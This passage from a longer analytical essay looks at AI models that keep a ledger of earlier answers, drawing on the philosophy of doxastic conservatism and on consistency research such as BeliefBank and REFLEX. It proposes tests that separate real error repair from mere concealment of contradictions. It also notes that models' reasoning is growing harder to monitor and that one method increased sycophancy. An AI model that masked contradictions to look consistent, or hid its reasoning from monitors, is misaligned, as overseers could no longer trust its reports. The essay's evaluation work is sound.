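Philosophers disagree about a similar question, whether keeping a belief gives it any standing of its own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, conservatives hold that believing something justifies it to some degree. The philosopher McGrath observes that people are conservative in practice, much as Harman thought they were entitled to be.

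The best argument for conservatism comes from forgotten evidence. Someone may have learned at school that E = mc² and forgotten every argument for it, yet it seems wrong to say they should stop believing it. A ledger entry without recorded reasons is similar, because the assistant may have had a good reason on Monday that nobody wrote down.

The philosopher Richard Feldman offers a counterexample. A detective has narrowed a crime to two suspects, Lefty and Righty, and the evidence against each is equally strong. Suppose the detective heard the evidence against Lefty first and came to believe that he did it. A simple conservative rule would let the detective keep that belief, although the order of the evidence has nothing to do with who is guilty. A ledger that always keeps the first answer has the same flaw, because a random choice of words may have determined which answer came first.

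Kevin McCain defends a version of conservatism that avoids this result. On his view, a person may keep a coherent belief until they have better reasons for the opposite, or equally good reasons for an opposite that fits their other beliefs at least as well. The detective should therefore suspend judgement. An assistant following this rule would keep Monday's factual claim if nobody had challenged it, but mark it as unresolved if the case against it were equally good.

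Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct at the start, and a language model is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. A stored "yes" raises the probability of "yes" to 80 percent. A fresh "no" brings it back to 50 percent, and a second fresh "no" raises the probability of "no" to 80 percent. The earlier answer therefore counts as one vote, with no extra weight for being first. If the sessions share their mistakes, several matching answers are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

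An answer copied from the ledger adds no evidence for the original answer. If the assistant read Monday's entry on Tuesday and Wednesday and repeated it, the ledger might show three matching answers when the model had produced only one independently. The software should therefore record whether the model could see the earlier entry when it answered. Otherwise, each repetition would make the first answer look better supported.

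Promises work differently, because promising the student a reading list gives the assistant a reason to send one. It would make no sense to sample three new answers on Tuesday and cancel the promise because two of them did not offer a list. If keeping the promise becomes impossible or harmful, the operator should tell her and, where possible, ask her to release the assistant from it.

Recommendations fall between factual claims and promises. The assistant can change its opinion, but the student may have paid the course fee because of Monday's advice, so reversing it could cost her money. The assistant should explain the change and, if she has already paid, advise her on whether to continue with the course.

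### Tests that separate repair from concealment

The most direct test is to run the same questions with and without the ledger and measure both accuracy and contradictions. If both improve with the ledger on, it is correcting some errors, but if only the contradictions disappear, it is hiding them. A rise in contradictions when the ledger is off shows how badly the system would perform if the search failed. It doesn't by itself count against the system, any more than Otto's confusion without his notebook would count against him.

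Kassner and colleagues made this comparison for both of their solver systems. In BeliefBank, accuracy rose along with consistency, while in REFLEX nearly all the gain was in consistency. Zhou and colleagues propose but do not run a related test, in which the operator replaces the model and keeps the surrounding software the same. If the results stay good after the swap, much of the reliability comes from the software. The coding system Ledger helped two different models, but it does not handle advice.

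A tester can also ask about consequences that nobody recorded. Suppose the ledger records that the statistics course has no entry requirements. In a new session, the tester asks whether the student must pass an algebra test before enrolling. The ledger contains no answer to repeat, so the model has to draw the conclusion itself. The tester then compares the rate of contradictions on such questions with the raw model's rate.

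In a version of this test, BeliefBank's reminders improved the model's answers to new questions even without the solver. This is evidence of some real repair, though in a small model answering simple questions about animals and plants. Calanzone and colleagues ran the equivalent test for training by teaching a model the conditions of rules and asking about their conclusions.

A tester can paraphrase a question to check whether the ledger works only when the user repeats the original wording. The tester might store the answer "yes" to "Should I take the evening course?" and later ask, "Would Tuesday evenings be better spent on something else?" If the advice still stands, the right answer is now "no", so the test also catches software that copies "yes" from the old entry. Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased questions for models without a ledger and found that the wording made little difference.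 A system with a ledger could do worse, because its search has to match the new wording to the old entry before the model can use it.

A more ambitious test would compare the ledger with the model's activations. Researchers could show the model a question without the stored answer, record its activations and train a simple classifier to predict from them which answer the model leans towards. They could then look for entries that the model repeats when it sees them, even though the classifier predicts the opposite answer. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

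Lindsey explains why models' written output may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A ledger built from what models write would then miss more of the reasons for their answers. Internal agreement would not prove an answer correct, either. In Africa and Mani's study, activation matching made the models' internal activations more similar across prompts but increased their sycophancy on average.

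The simplest safeguard is to publish the raw model's contradiction rate beside the whole system's, together with the accuracy of both. Kassner and colleagues did this for BeliefBank and REFLEX, as did Salla and colleagues for their solver. Reports should also state how often each version gives a definite answer, because a system can avoid contradictions by abstaining. For the assistant that repeats its first answer, the published contradiction rates would be 32 percent without the ledger and zero with it, and accuracy would be 80 percent in both cases.
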